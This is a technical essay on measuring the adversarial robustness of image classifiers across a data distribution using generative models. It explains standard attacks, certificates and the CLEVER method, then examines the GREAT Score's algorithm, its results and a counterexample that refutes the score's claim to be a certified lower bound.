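# Measuring adversarial robustness over a whole data distribution with generative models

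## Local robustness measures and what "global" can mean

An image classifier gives each class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that someone can usually make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. A change chosen to alter a classifier's answer is called an adversarial perturbation, and a classifier's resistance to such changes is its adversarial robustness. Robustness matters wherever people have a motive to fool a classifier, as with malware detectors or face recognition, and many researchers work on improving and measuring it.

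Evaluators usually measure adversarial robustness one input at a time. For each test image, they estimate how large a perturbation it takes to produce a wrong answer, then they add up the results. Newer measures aim to cover the whole distribution the images come from, using a generative model (a program that produces synthetic images) as a stand-in for that distribution. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) proposed the best-known of these measures. Every distribution-wide figure still starts from some measure at a single input.

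### The minimal perturbation, and attacks that bound it from above

Write x for an input, y for its correct class and δ for a perturbation. The minimal perturbation of x is

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the classifier's answer on x + δ is not y,

and Δ(x) = 0 if the classifier is already wrong on x. The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two are not interchangeable: a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by 8/255 (eight brightness levels out of 255) gives a perturbation with L-infinity size 0.031 and L2 size 1.74.

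For a large network nobody can compute Δ(x) exactly in reasonable time. What researchers can do is bracket it.

An attack is a search for a perturbation that works. Any success is an upper bound, because the minimal perturbation can be no larger than the one the attacker found. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), fixes a size ε in advance and starts from a random point in the norm ball of radius ε around x. It then computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, takes a small step that increases the loss, and projects the result back into the ball if the step has left it. For the L-infinity norm one step is

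xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ℓ(xₜ, y) ),

where ℓ is the loss, α the step size and Π the projection. The settings are up to the evaluator. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, took 20 steps of size ε/4 with three random restarts and kept the worst outcome for each image.

PGD tests whether it can find a perturbation within one chosen size that changes the answer. The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 estimates Δ(x) directly by minimizing the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that applies while the answer is still correct. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, one looks for the nearest point on the boundary between classes, and one, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes without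 using gradients.

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial perturbation exists, because the search may have missed one. Attack-based figures therefore err toward overestimating robustness.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of x within some distance, called the certified radius, changes the classifier's answer. The certified radius is therefore a lower bound on Δ(x). The simplest certificate depends on how far the correct class's score is ahead of the others and how fast that lead can shrink as x changes.

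Let c be the class the classifier gives for x, which is assumed correct, let j be any other class, and let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the lead of c over j. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L, so that its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < g(x)/L. Class j cannot overtake c before that. Doing this for each rival class and taking the smallest result gives the certified radius, the minimum over j of g(x)/L, where both g and L depend on j. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove the result in this form for general norms. They also give the local version, which needs L only inside a ball of radius R around x and in return certifies nothing beyond R.

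Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on some image, and the first class is correct. Its lead over the second class is 0.5 and can shrink by at most 2 per unit of L2 distance. Its lead over the third is 0.6 and can shrink by at most 4. The two radii are 0.5/2 = 0.25 and 0.6/4 = 0.15, so the certified radius is 0.15. The third class sets this limit, even though the second is the runner-up. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.4, Δ(x) must lie between 0.15 and 0.4.

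Multiplying all the classifier's outputs by ten does not change its answer on any input, so its minimal perturbations stay the same. Its confidence margins grow tenfold, but so do the Lipschitz constants, so the radii do not change. Without control on the Lipschitz constant, a confidence margin therefore gives no information about distance.

L is hard to find. Multiplying together the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid value, but usually one so large that the radius is nearly useless. Exact methods avoid this problem but are slow. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) say in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that verifying a single input takes a few hours for a network of only a few hundred neurons.

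One way out is to change the classifier so that its Lipschitz behaviour is known in advance. This is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. Take any base classifier, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times over, and answer with the class that comes up most often. If the winning class comes up with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then no perturbation with L2 size below

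σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 the radius is 0.64; with p = 0.99 it is 1.16. The argument is again a margin over a Lipschitz constant. Averaging over Gaussian noise smooths out the base classifier, and after the transformation Φ⁻¹ the probability of a class can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however jagged the base network is.

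An evaluator cannot compute p exactly and must estimate it by running the network on many noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base network run once on a clean image.

### CLEVER, and why an estimated bound is not a bound

Weng and colleagues instead estimated L by sampling. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), can be computed for a network without modifying it. The method draws random points in a ball around x and records the size of the gradient of g at each. The local Lipschitz constant L is the largest gradient size anywhere in the ball, and the largest value in a finite sample will generally be smaller. The method therefore groups the sample into batches, keeps the largest value from each, and fits a distribution to these maxima using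 extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in samples. The upper endpoint of the fitted distribution is the estimate of L, and the score is the lead divided by this estimate.

The results look plausible. On a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR images (a standard set of small colour photographs), Weng and colleagues obtained an average score of 0.024 for the runner-up class, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed perturbations of 0.101 on average. On a much larger ImageNet network, the figures were 0.142 and 0.206. The scores are below the attack's distances, as a true lower bound must be, but this is a weak test because many wrong estimates would also pass it.

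Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, built a case in which CLEVER greatly overestimates robustness. In it, a fragile network receives its input through a staircase function that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The network behaves almost exactly as before and is just as fragile. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient at a randomly drawn point is zero with probability one. CLEVER therefore treats the network as a constant function and returns a very high score. A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant and so falls outside the method's assumptions, but replacing each jump with a steep, narrow ramp fixes this. Making the ramps narrower can reduce the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient to any desired level above zero.

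This is gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless but the network remains vulnerable. The objection is serious because gradient masking also defeats gradient-based attacks. An attack should overestimate the smallest adversarial perturbation and a certificate should underestimate it, so that the true value lies between them. Under gradient masking, the attack and CLEVER both overestimate it, on the same networks and for the same reason.

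In their reply, Weng and colleagues treated the staircase as a solved problem. An evaluator who can see inside the network knows about the rounding step and can compute gradients as though that step passed its input through unchanged, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They tried this on the ImageNet network with two masking steps, a cruder rounding of colours and JPEG compression. The scores for the runner-up class fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with the rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither step raised them.

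This fix addresses Goodfellow's example better than his broader objection, because it relies on the evaluator knowing where the gradient disappears. Goodfellow also objected that rounding error can make gradients vanish without warning, so someone with a good score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the estimate failed. Weng and colleagues reply that they use the network's raw outputs and many random sample points, which makes such failures less likely. That is reasonable for a diagnostic tool, but a certificate has to meet a higher standard.

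### From single inputs to a leaderboard

To compare whole classifiers, researchers fix a perturbation size ε and count. Robust accuracy at ε is

ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs with Δ(x) > ε.

At ε = 0, ρ(ε) is the clean accuracy. The fraction of inputs that survive an attack is again an upper bound on the true ρ(ε), and the fraction whose certified radius exceeds ε is a lower bound.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its largest table covers CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. One entry, a small network, has both lower and upper bounds on its robust accuracy. The proven lower bound is 32.24%, and accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 points. This precision comes with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, compared with 94.78% for an ordinary network on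 the same list, whose accuracy under attack is 0.0%.

Nearly all other entries have only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and new attacks sometimes lower it. The leaderboard accepts results from adaptive attacks, which people design against one particular defence, and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack using BPDA. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. To limit such drops, RobustBench generally admits only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimization loop when they classify, because other defences often just make gradient-based attacks harder to run.

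In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, and the newest entries dated from 2024. The best CIFAR-100 entry had 42.66% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from four of the benchmark's tables with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 points (CIFAR-10, L2) to 17.5 points (CIFAR-100). Bunzel ranks MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model because he sorts by AutoAttack accuracy alone. The leaderboard ranks it second because it counts the adaptive attack.

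Progress on this old problem has therefore been slow. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness inside norm balls as a toy problem that remains largely unsolved, and notes that much of the field has left it for language models, where success is even harder to define. Work on better attacks continues. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) pooled attacks that each search for the minimal perturbation, and took the best result for each image. They then scored AutoAttack by how close it comes to the pooled result over all perturbation sizes, with 100% for a perfect match. On 13 models that they had not used to tune their own method, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% for L-infinity perturbations and between 93.7% and nearly 100% for L2. The reference point is only the best of a set of attacks, and they had to reconstruct AutoAttack's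 curve from ten perturbation sizes per model. Still, the L-infinity scores suggest that the leaderboard's numbers are fairly accurate for the kind of model it admits.

### Generators

A test set is a finite sample from an unknown distribution, whereas a generator can produce unlimited images through a known procedure, by drawing a new latent code z for each one. The latent code is a vector of random numbers, usually drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the generator is a function G that turns it into an image G(z).

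Two kinds of generative model matter here. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training ideally stops when the second network can do no better than chance. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to real images step by step until only noise is left. Running the learned reversal from pure noise produces a new image. Either kind can be conditional, meaning it takes a class label y along with the latent code z, written G(z|y). Conditioning is useful for measuring robustness because Δ(x) depends on the correct class, and a conditional generator supplies a label with each image, so the images need no separate labeling. However, an image may not match its label. If G produces something that looks like a dog when given the label "cat", a classifier that answers "dog" counts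 as wrong.

### Three meanings of "global"

Authors who write "global robustness" have meant at least three different things, and a guarantee in one sense can be worthless in another.

In the first sense, global robustness is an average over a test set. Wenjie Ruan and colleagues (2018) define it as the mean of the largest radius around each input that contains no adversarial example, and they compute lower and upper bounds on that mean for the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels change. The mean does not measure robustness around images outside the test set.

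In the second sense, global robustness is a property of every possible input, including images of pure static that no camera would record. Taken literally, this is impossible for any classifier that gives more than one answer, because inputs right beside the boundary between classes have minimal perturbations close to zero. Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, get around this by adding an output for "no answer". They require that two inputs within distance ε of each other never receive different classes, although one of them may receive no answer. Anan Kabaha and Dana Drachsler-Cohen (2024) instead look for the smallest confidence margin above which every input keeps its class under a given perturbation. These guarantees are strong, but they don't involve a data distribution, so they don't measure how often real images fall into the region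 where the network abstains or has a small margin.

In the third sense, which is the one meant from here on, global robustness is an expectation over the data distribution. Li and colleagues write it as

Ω(f) = E[Δ(x)] = ∫ Δ(x) p(x) dx,

where f is the classifier and p the probability density of the data. It is the minimal perturbation one should expect on an input drawn at random from wherever the inputs come from.

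Neither Δ nor p is available, so a practical measure has to replace both. It replaces Δ(x) with some computable g(x). If g(x) ≤ Δ(x) for every x, the mean of g is a certified lower bound on the expectation Ω(f). If the inequality fails for some inputs, the mean of g may still be below Ω(f), but there is no longer a general proof that it is. The measure replaces p with either a test set or a generator, and with a generator, any proof applies to the generator's images. Finally, it replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of draws. This step is the least problematic because standard inequalities limit the error for a given number of draws.

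One argument for using a generator instead of a test set is that it reduces sampling noise. Li and colleagues ranked ImageNet models by AutoAttack on 10,000 randomly chosen test images, repeated this a hundred times, and found an average ranking coefficient of 0.907 against the ranking on all 50,000 images. This shows that small samples are noisy, but more test images would reduce the noise just as well. A generator can produce unlimited images, but it introduces a different error because its distribution differs from the real one, and drawing more samples does not reduce that error.

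### What a mean hides

Even an exact value of Ω(f) would not determine a model's robust accuracy at a given ε. Suppose model A has a minimal perturbation of 0.5 on every input, while model B has 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, so B misclassifies half the inputs even without an attack. Both models have a mean of 0.5. At ε = 0.4, A's robust accuracy is 100% and B's is 50%. At ε = 0.6, A's drops to 0% while B's stays at 50%, so the ranking reverses.

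The mean minimal perturbation guarantees little about robust accuracy at size ε, which is the share of inputs with Δ(x) > ε. If no input has a minimal perturbation above some maximum M, then for any ε below the mean this share is at least (mean − ε)/(M − ε). With a mean of 0.5, M = 1 and ε = 0.4, the guaranteed robust accuracy is one sixth, or about 17%. A model attains this bound if its minimal perturbation is exactly 0.4 on five sixths of the inputs and 1 on the rest. Without a maximum, the mean guarantees no positive robust accuracy, since a few extremely robust inputs could account for the entire mean.

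The robustness curve, which plots ρ(ε) against ε, is a fuller report than robustness at one value of ε. Niklas Risse and colleagues argued for it in 2020, saying that comparisons at a single ε miss how classifiers differ overall. When Scionis and colleagues later varied ε for AutoAttack, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two in the L-infinity ranking.

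They rank models by the area under the curve, divided by the area that the best result for each image would give. This removes the choice of ε, but the area before division is just the mean minimal perturbation, because each of n test inputs adds 1/n to the curve's height until ε reaches its minimal perturbation, and nothing afterwards. Model A's curve is a rectangle of height 1 and width 0.5, and model B's has height 0.5 and width 1, so they tie when ranked by area. If the local measure is a real certificate, the same computations give a lower bound on the whole curve, so there is no need to settle for the mean. The bound at each ε is the share of inputs whose certified radius exceeds ε.

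## The GREAT Score: how it is computed and what its authors measured

The GREAT Score, short for "global robustness evaluation of adversarial perturbation using generative models", replaces the data distribution with a generator and the minimal perturbation with a rescaled confidence margin. Zaitang Li and Tsung-Yi Ho of the Chinese University of Hong Kong developed it with Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, who had also worked on CLEVER. Li and colleagues first described it in 2022 at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), and presented a longer version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. The formula and the two theorems are the same in both, but the NeurIPS version adds diffusion models, a calibration procedure and an audit of online services. In 2022 they offered the score as an alternative to existing robustness benchmarks, and in 2024 they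 made the slightly more modest claim that it complements them.

The GREAT Score is meant to solve three problems. Test images may be a poor sample of the distribution they come from, as the shifting ImageNet rankings from samples of 10,000 images suggested. Many methods need the network's weights or gradients, so an outsider cannot apply them to a commercial service that returns only its answers. Attacks and verification methods are also slow. The GREAT Score needs only a generator and one forward pass (a single run of the classifier from input to output) per image.

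### The algorithm

The procedure that Li and colleagues give is short:

1. Draw a class label y at random.
2. Draw a latent code z from a standard Gaussian distribution and generate the image x = G(z|y).
3. Run the classifier on x once and read off its outputs f₁(x), …, f_K(x), one for each of the K classes and each between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the local score g(x) = √(π/2) · max{ f_y(x) − the largest other output, 0 }.
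5. Repeat for n images and average the local scores.

Suppose the generator draws the label "cat" and the classifier outputs 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and less for everything else. The confidence margin is 0.4, and multiplying it by √(π/2), about 1.253, gives a local score of 0.50. If a second cat image gets 0.3 for cat and 0.7 for dog, the margin is negative and the local score is zero, as is the minimal perturbation of any misclassified input. A third image, with 0.95 for the correct label and 0.05 for the next most likely, scores 1.13. The GREAT Score over these three images is the mean of their local scores, 0.54.

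A margin cannot exceed 1, so neither a local score nor the average can exceed 1.253. This ceiling is an L2 distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and it does not grow with the size of the image. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 1.253 changes each number by nearly six brightness levels out of 255. An ImageNet classifier typically receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, so even the highest possible score corresponds to an evenly spread change of less than one level per number.

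Li and colleagues describe the result as a certified lower bound on true global robustness. Their first theorem is that the mean of g over the generator's images is at most Ω(f), the mean minimal L2 perturbation, when Ω(f) is also averaged over the generator's images. They also claim that each local score is a certified radius for its own image. A certified radius is normally a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, but none of the five steps measures a Lipschitz constant. The score instead multiplies the margin by √(π/2), the reciprocal of √(2/π), which bounds how fast any function with values between 0 and 1 can change once it has been averaged over standard Gaussian noise. The claim depends on whether this bound also applies to the classifier.

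### How many images the average needs

An average over n images only estimates the mean over everything the generator can produce. The second theorem concerns this sampling error. Let ε be the error one will tolerate and δ the probability of exceeding it that one will accept (neither letter stands for a perturbation here). Then the average lies within ε of the generator's mean with probability at least 1 − δ if

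n ≥ 32e · ln(2/δ) / ε²,

where e is about 2.718.

Li and colleagues used 500 images. With δ = 0.05, 32e · ln(2/δ) is about 321, so ε = √(321/500) ≈ 0.80. For a model with a score of 0.507, an error of up to 0.80 in either direction allows every value from 0 to the ceiling, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that model. The error in the score is larger still, at 1.00, because the proof leaves out the factor √(π/2) for simplicity and the 0.80 applies to the average margin. Reducing the margin's error to 0.05 would take about 128,000 images.

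The data are not to blame for this. The proof relies on a general inequality that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2021, which also covers quantities with no fixed upper limit. Local scores do have one, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, applies to them directly and gives an error of

1.253 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) ≈ 0.076

for the same 500 images and the same 95% confidence. For equal precision it needs about 1/174 as many images as the published theorem does.

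Even ±0.076 is wide compared with the differences between models. Two of the strongest CIFAR-10 models score 0.507 and 0.534, a gap of 0.027. Intervals of ±0.076 stop overlapping only when two scores are at least 0.152 apart, and no two neighbours in the ranking of 17 models differ by more than 0.094. The real errors are probably smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of local scores. Scoring both models on the same images also cancels part of the sampling error in the comparison. Li and colleagues recomputed one model's score with sample sizes from 50 to 10,000 and found it quite stable from about 500 images on. That is enough for a rough score, but ranking two models 0.027 apart takes more images. About 16,000 per model would narrow each interval to about ±0.0135, half the gap, and would take only about ten minutes even for the slowest of the 17 models.

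### Scores beside attack distances

The 17 CIFAR-10 models were all those on RobustBench's L2 list with nonzero accuracy under AutoAttack at perturbation size 0.5. Their robust accuracies ranged from 66.09% to 82.32%. The images came from StyleGAN2, a GAN. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues scored five models on images from another GAN, BigGAN. RobustBench has no L2 table for ImageNet, so they compared those five scores with leaderboard accuracies under L-infinity perturbations, although the score measures L2 robustness.

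A network's raw outputs can be any number, so they must be converted to values between 0 and 1 before step 4. For CIFAR-10, GREAT Score uses the sigmoid function, which converts each class's output separately. It reports that the sigmoid version breaks down with 1,000 classes, so for ImageNet it uses softmax, which makes the outputs add up to 1. This choice has a large effect on the score. Suppose an image has raw outputs of 5 for the correct class, 2 for the runner-up and far below zero for the rest. The sigmoid turns the top two into 0.993 and 0.881, for a local score of 0.14. Softmax turns them into 0.953 and 0.047, for a local score of 1.13. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores are therefore not on the same scale.

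To compare the CIFAR-10 scores with distances an attacker can reach, Li and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same generated images and averaged the sizes of the perturbations it found. The table lists nine of the 17 models under their leaderboard names.

| Model | GREAT Score | Mean Carlini-Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|
| Augustin_WRN | 0.583 | 1.332 |
| Augustin2020Adversarial | 0.569 | 1.285 |
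| Gowal_extra | 0.534 | 1.324 |
| Rebuffi_extra | 0.507 | 1.859 |
| Rebuffi_70_ddpm | 0.451 | 1.943 |
| Rony2019Decoupling | 0.275 | 1.165 |
| Wu2020Adversarial | 0.128 | 1.369 |
| Gowal | 0.124 | 1.253 |
| Ding2020MMA | 0.112 | 1.095 |

Every score is below the attack's distance, as a lower bound would be, but that distance ranges from 2.3 to 10.7 times the score across the 17 models. The two Gowal models differ only in that one had extra training images. Its score is more than four times the other's, but the attack's distance is only 6% larger. The score evidently depends on something that hardly affects the attack's distance, and the obvious candidate is how confident each network's outputs are.

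The attack distances are less reliable than their three decimal places suggest. In the workshop version, Li and colleagues reported mean Carlini-Wagner distances of only 0.55 to 0.65 for what appear to be the same models, a third to a half of the later figures. Fourteen of the 17 GREAT Scores are identical in the two versions, so the images were probably the same too. For Augustin2020Adversarial, the score is 0.569 in both versions, but the attack distance is 0.57 in the workshop version and 1.285 in the later one. The attack settings changed from 100 iterations at a learning rate of 0.01 to 200 iterations at half that rate, which does not obviously explain such a large increase. Both distances are upper bounds, so the smaller one is more informative. If both versions average successful attacks on the same images, the true mean can exceed the score by much less than the table suggests, and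 by almost nothing for Augustin2020Adversarial.

Li and colleagues also compared local scores with attack results for 20 generated images, all run through Rebuffi_extra. Each score was smaller than the perturbation the attack found. For 500 images, they plotted the share with a local score above r and the robust accuracy under AutoAttack at perturbation size r, for r from 0 to 1. Both curves fall as r grows, but the local score curve reaches zero while some images are still classified correctly under AutoAttack. They suggest that AutoAttack may have missed adversarial examples at the larger sizes. That is possible, but a gap would appear at large enough sizes even if it had missed none, because the local score cannot exceed 1.253, however far away the nearest adversarial example is.

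On ImageNet, the five scores were 0.504, 0.449, 0.443, 0.275 and 0.273. The three highest belong to networks based on ResNet-50 or a wider version of it, along with one from a standard robustness library. Each score was computed from 500 images, which is enough to clearly separate the top three from the bottom two but leaves the order within each group uncertain.

### Run time

The time saving is the least disputable result. On one consumer graphics card, a GTX 2080 Ti, the GREAT Score took between 0.007 and 0.038 seconds per image, depending on the network, while AutoAttack took between 3.6 and 61 seconds. Scoring all 17 CIFAR-10 models on 500 images each therefore takes a little over two minutes, and running AutoAttack on them takes about 47 hours.

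Li and colleagues report that GREAT Score is around 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack, but the run times in the same paper give a speed-up of 450 to 1,800 times. The earlier workshop version lists the same AutoAttack times but shorter GREAT Score times, which give about 660 to 2,200 times. The published range probably comes from those older measurements. Either way, the speed-up is at least in the hundreds. GREAT Score's run time grows in proportion to the number of images. A ResNet-50 took 3.3 seconds with 500 images and 13.0 seconds with 2,000.

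These times exclude training the generator, which is fair when a suitable one already exists. They also exclude calibration, an optional step that tunes an output temperature so that the scores agree with attack results. Calibration requires running a Carlini-Wagner attack on every image, the kind of computation the score was designed to avoid.

### An audit of six online services

The GREAT Score needs only a model's outputs, so it can be tried on systems whose owners disclose nothing else. Li and colleagues scored six face-recognition services that take a photograph of a person and return a probability for each of two genders. The faces came from InterFaceGAN, a generator with controls for attributes such as age and glasses, so the audit required no photographs of real people. They generated four groups of 500 faces each: old, young, with eyeglasses and without.

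| Service | Old | Young | With eyeglasses | Without eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaFace | 0.950 | 0.662 | 0.547 | 0.973 |
| Inferdo | 0.707 | 0.487 | 0.458 | 0.669 |
| ARSA-Technology | 1.033 | 0.958 | 0.739 | 1.082 |
| DeepFace | 0.979 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Baidu | 1.097 | 1.029 | 0.931 | 1.134 |
| Luxand | 1.091 | 0.912 | 0.673 | 1.010 |

All six services score lower on faces with glasses, by 0.20 (Baidu) to 0.43 (BetaFace). All of these differences exceed 0.152, the point at which the intervals for two 500-image samples stop overlapping, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gaps. Li and colleagues suggest that the services may rely on eyeglasses as a spurious cue to gender. All six also score lower on young faces than on old ones. Li and colleagues single out BetaFace, Inferdo and DeepFace for this age gap and call the others comparable, but Luxand's gap of 0.18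 is close to DeepFace's 0.21. Only the age gaps of ARSA-Technology and Baidu, both under 0.08, are small enough to be noise.

It is harder to tell whether these are gaps in robustness. When a service gives two answers probabilities that add up to 1, its local score is 1.253 · (2p − 1), where p is the probability of the correct answer, or zero if the service is wrong. Baidu's 0.931 on faces with glasses could come from a service that is always right with an average confidence of 87%, or from one that is always fully confident but right only 74% of the time, even without an attack. Clean accuracy for each group would help distinguish these cases, but Li and colleagues report only the scores.

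InterFaceGAN produces faces without gender labels, so the authors used the predictions of another classifier, FAN, as the correct answers. A service gets zero for any face where its prediction differs from FAN's, even if FAN is wrong. If FAN makes more errors on faces with glasses, all six services would lose points on that group, and the table would show the same consistent drop. A sample of faces labelled by people would have shown how much of the drop comes from FAN's labels.

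To check the scores, the authors ran Square Attack on DeepFace with perturbations of size 2 and 100 queries per image. Accuracy under attack was 84.4% for old faces and 72.6% for young ones, and 89.0% for faces without glasses and 65.8% for faces with them. In both pairs, the group with the higher score also had the higher accuracy. This is weak support, because two comparisons would both agree with the score one time in four by chance, and because accuracy under attack also counts any mistakes the service was already making, judged by the same FAN labels. The orders also differ slightly across all four groups, since old faces have the highest score but faces without glasses have the highest accuracy under attack. If the perturbation size is in L2, as in the rest of the paper, it exceeds the score's maximum of 1.253, so the test can check the order of the groups but not the certified distances.

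## Is the GREAT Score a lower bound on the minimal perturbation?

Li and colleagues claim that each local score is a certified radius for its own image, and that the mean local score is at most the mean minimal perturbation of the generator's images. The first claim implies the second, but not the reverse, because the mean score can be below the mean minimal perturbation even when many local scores exceed the minimal perturbations of their own images.

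Neither claim is true in general. The proof fails at two steps, a simple two-class example refutes the theorem, and the published results for ten of the 17 CIFAR-10 models contradict the claim about single images. These objections come from working through the proof and recomputing the published tables, not from a published critique.

### The proof

Li and colleagues start from the margin certificate in the CLEVER paper, which is a confidence margin divided by its Lipschitz constant. Averaging over Gaussian noise gives them a Lipschitz constant they don't have to measure.

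Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, however jagged, and let H(x) be the average of h(x + ε) over Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The lemma is that H has Lipschitz constant √(2/π)/σ in the L2 norm. Li and colleagues take it from lecture notes by Jerry Li, and it follows quickly from an identity named after the statistician Charles Stein:

∇H(x) = E[ ε · h(x + ε) ] / σ².

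The slope of H along a unit vector u is the mean of (u·ε) · h(x + ε), divided by σ². Since h lies between 0 and 1, this slope is at most the mean of |u·ε| divided by σ², which is √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.798 for σ = 1. Intuitively, a small shift of x hardly changes which points the noise reaches, so the average cannot change quickly even if h jumps.

Now let g′(x) be the confidence margin on x, or zero if the margin is negative, so that the local score is √(π/2) · g′(x). Let m be the mean of g′(G(z)) over all latent codes z. The latent codes are Gaussian with σ = 1, so m is an average over Gaussian noise, and Li and colleagues apply the lemma to it. They conclude that for any input perturbation δ,

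E[ g′(G(z) + δ) ] ≥ m − √(2/π) · ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ < √(π/2) · m, which is the GREAT Score. A minimal perturbation brings the margin to zero, so they reason that no minimal perturbation can be smaller than the GREAT Score, and therefore that the mean minimal perturbation can't be either.

Taken literally, this last step implies that every generated image has a minimal perturbation at least as large as the score. This can't be true if the score is positive and the classifier gets even one generated image wrong, because the minimal perturbation of a misclassified image is zero by definition.

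### A counterexample

Suppose an input is a single number between 0 and 1. The generator produces 0.49 for class A and 0.51 for class B, whatever the latent code. The classifier's output for class B is

f_B(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.5))),

and its output for class A is 1 − f_B(x). This is a steep switch from A to B at 0.5.

The classifier is right on both inputs and very confident. At 0.51 its output for B is 0.99995, so the margin is 0.9999 and the local score is 1.253. The local score at 0.49 is the same by symmetry, so the GREAT Score, which is the mean of the two, is also 1.253. But moving either input by 0.01 brings it to the threshold, so the mean minimal perturbation is 0.01 and the supposed lower bound is about 125 times too high.

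The example meets every condition of the theorem and doesn't depend on the generator being so simple. Spreading the generated values a little around 0.49 and 0.51 would change the figures only slightly, and the same construction works for images if the two classes differ in one pixel. A real generator's classes are much further apart, but the example is still relevant because ordinary undefended networks are also often very confident about images close to a decision boundary.

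A genuine margin certificate gives a valid bound for this classifier. The classifier's margin changes by at most 500 per unit of distance, so the certified radius is 0.9999/500, or about 0.002, which is below 0.01. The GREAT Score would be a valid certificate if the margin could change by at most 0.798 per unit of distance, but the method doesn't check this.

### Shifting the latent code is different from shifting the image

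The lemma limits how much an average changes when its Gaussian variable shifts. In the GREAT Score that variable is the latent code, so the lemma compares the mean of g′(G(z)) with the mean of g′(G(z + w)), where w is a shift in the latent code. Li and colleagues instead compare the first mean with the mean of g′(G(z) + δ), where δ is added to the image, which need not have the same number of values as the latent code.

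In the counterexample, shifting the latent code changes nothing, so the lemma holds trivially. But lowering both inputs by 0.02 moves class B's input to 0.49, which the classifier labels A. Class A's input moves to 0.47 and is still classified correctly. The mean margin drops from 0.9999 to 0.5, but the inequality in the proof limits the drop to 0.016.

This step of the proof also changed between versions. In the first preprint, from April 2023, Li and colleagues wrote the average as g′ smoothed with Gaussian noise, without the generator. In the NeurIPS version they smooth the combined function g′(G(·)), and the published text still contains an editing note saying that the equations have been modified. Smoothing g′ directly does limit the effect of shifting an input, but the average is then over noise added to that input rather than over the generator's images. Including the generator gives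 the intended average, but the lemma no longer covers shifts of the image G(z), although both versions of the proof add δ to it.

Because of this mistake, the lower bound depends on the units of the latent code, which don't affect the images, so the argument can't be a valid proof. Suppose someone draws latent codes with a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 1, and modifies the generator to divide each code by 1,000 before using it. The generator still produces the same images with the same probabilities, so the classifier's minimal perturbations don't change. But the lemma's constant is now 1,000 times smaller, which makes the proof's lower bound 1,000 times larger. For a model with a GREAT Score of 0.5, the mean minimal perturbation would have to be at least 500, but no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55.4 apart in L2 distance when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

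If G(z) is a fixed image plus Gaussian noise z, then adding δ to the code adds δ to the image. The inequality is correct in this special case, which is the setting of randomized smoothing. Image generators transform their codes in more complicated ways, so this case doesn't cover them.

### A minimal perturbation is different for every image

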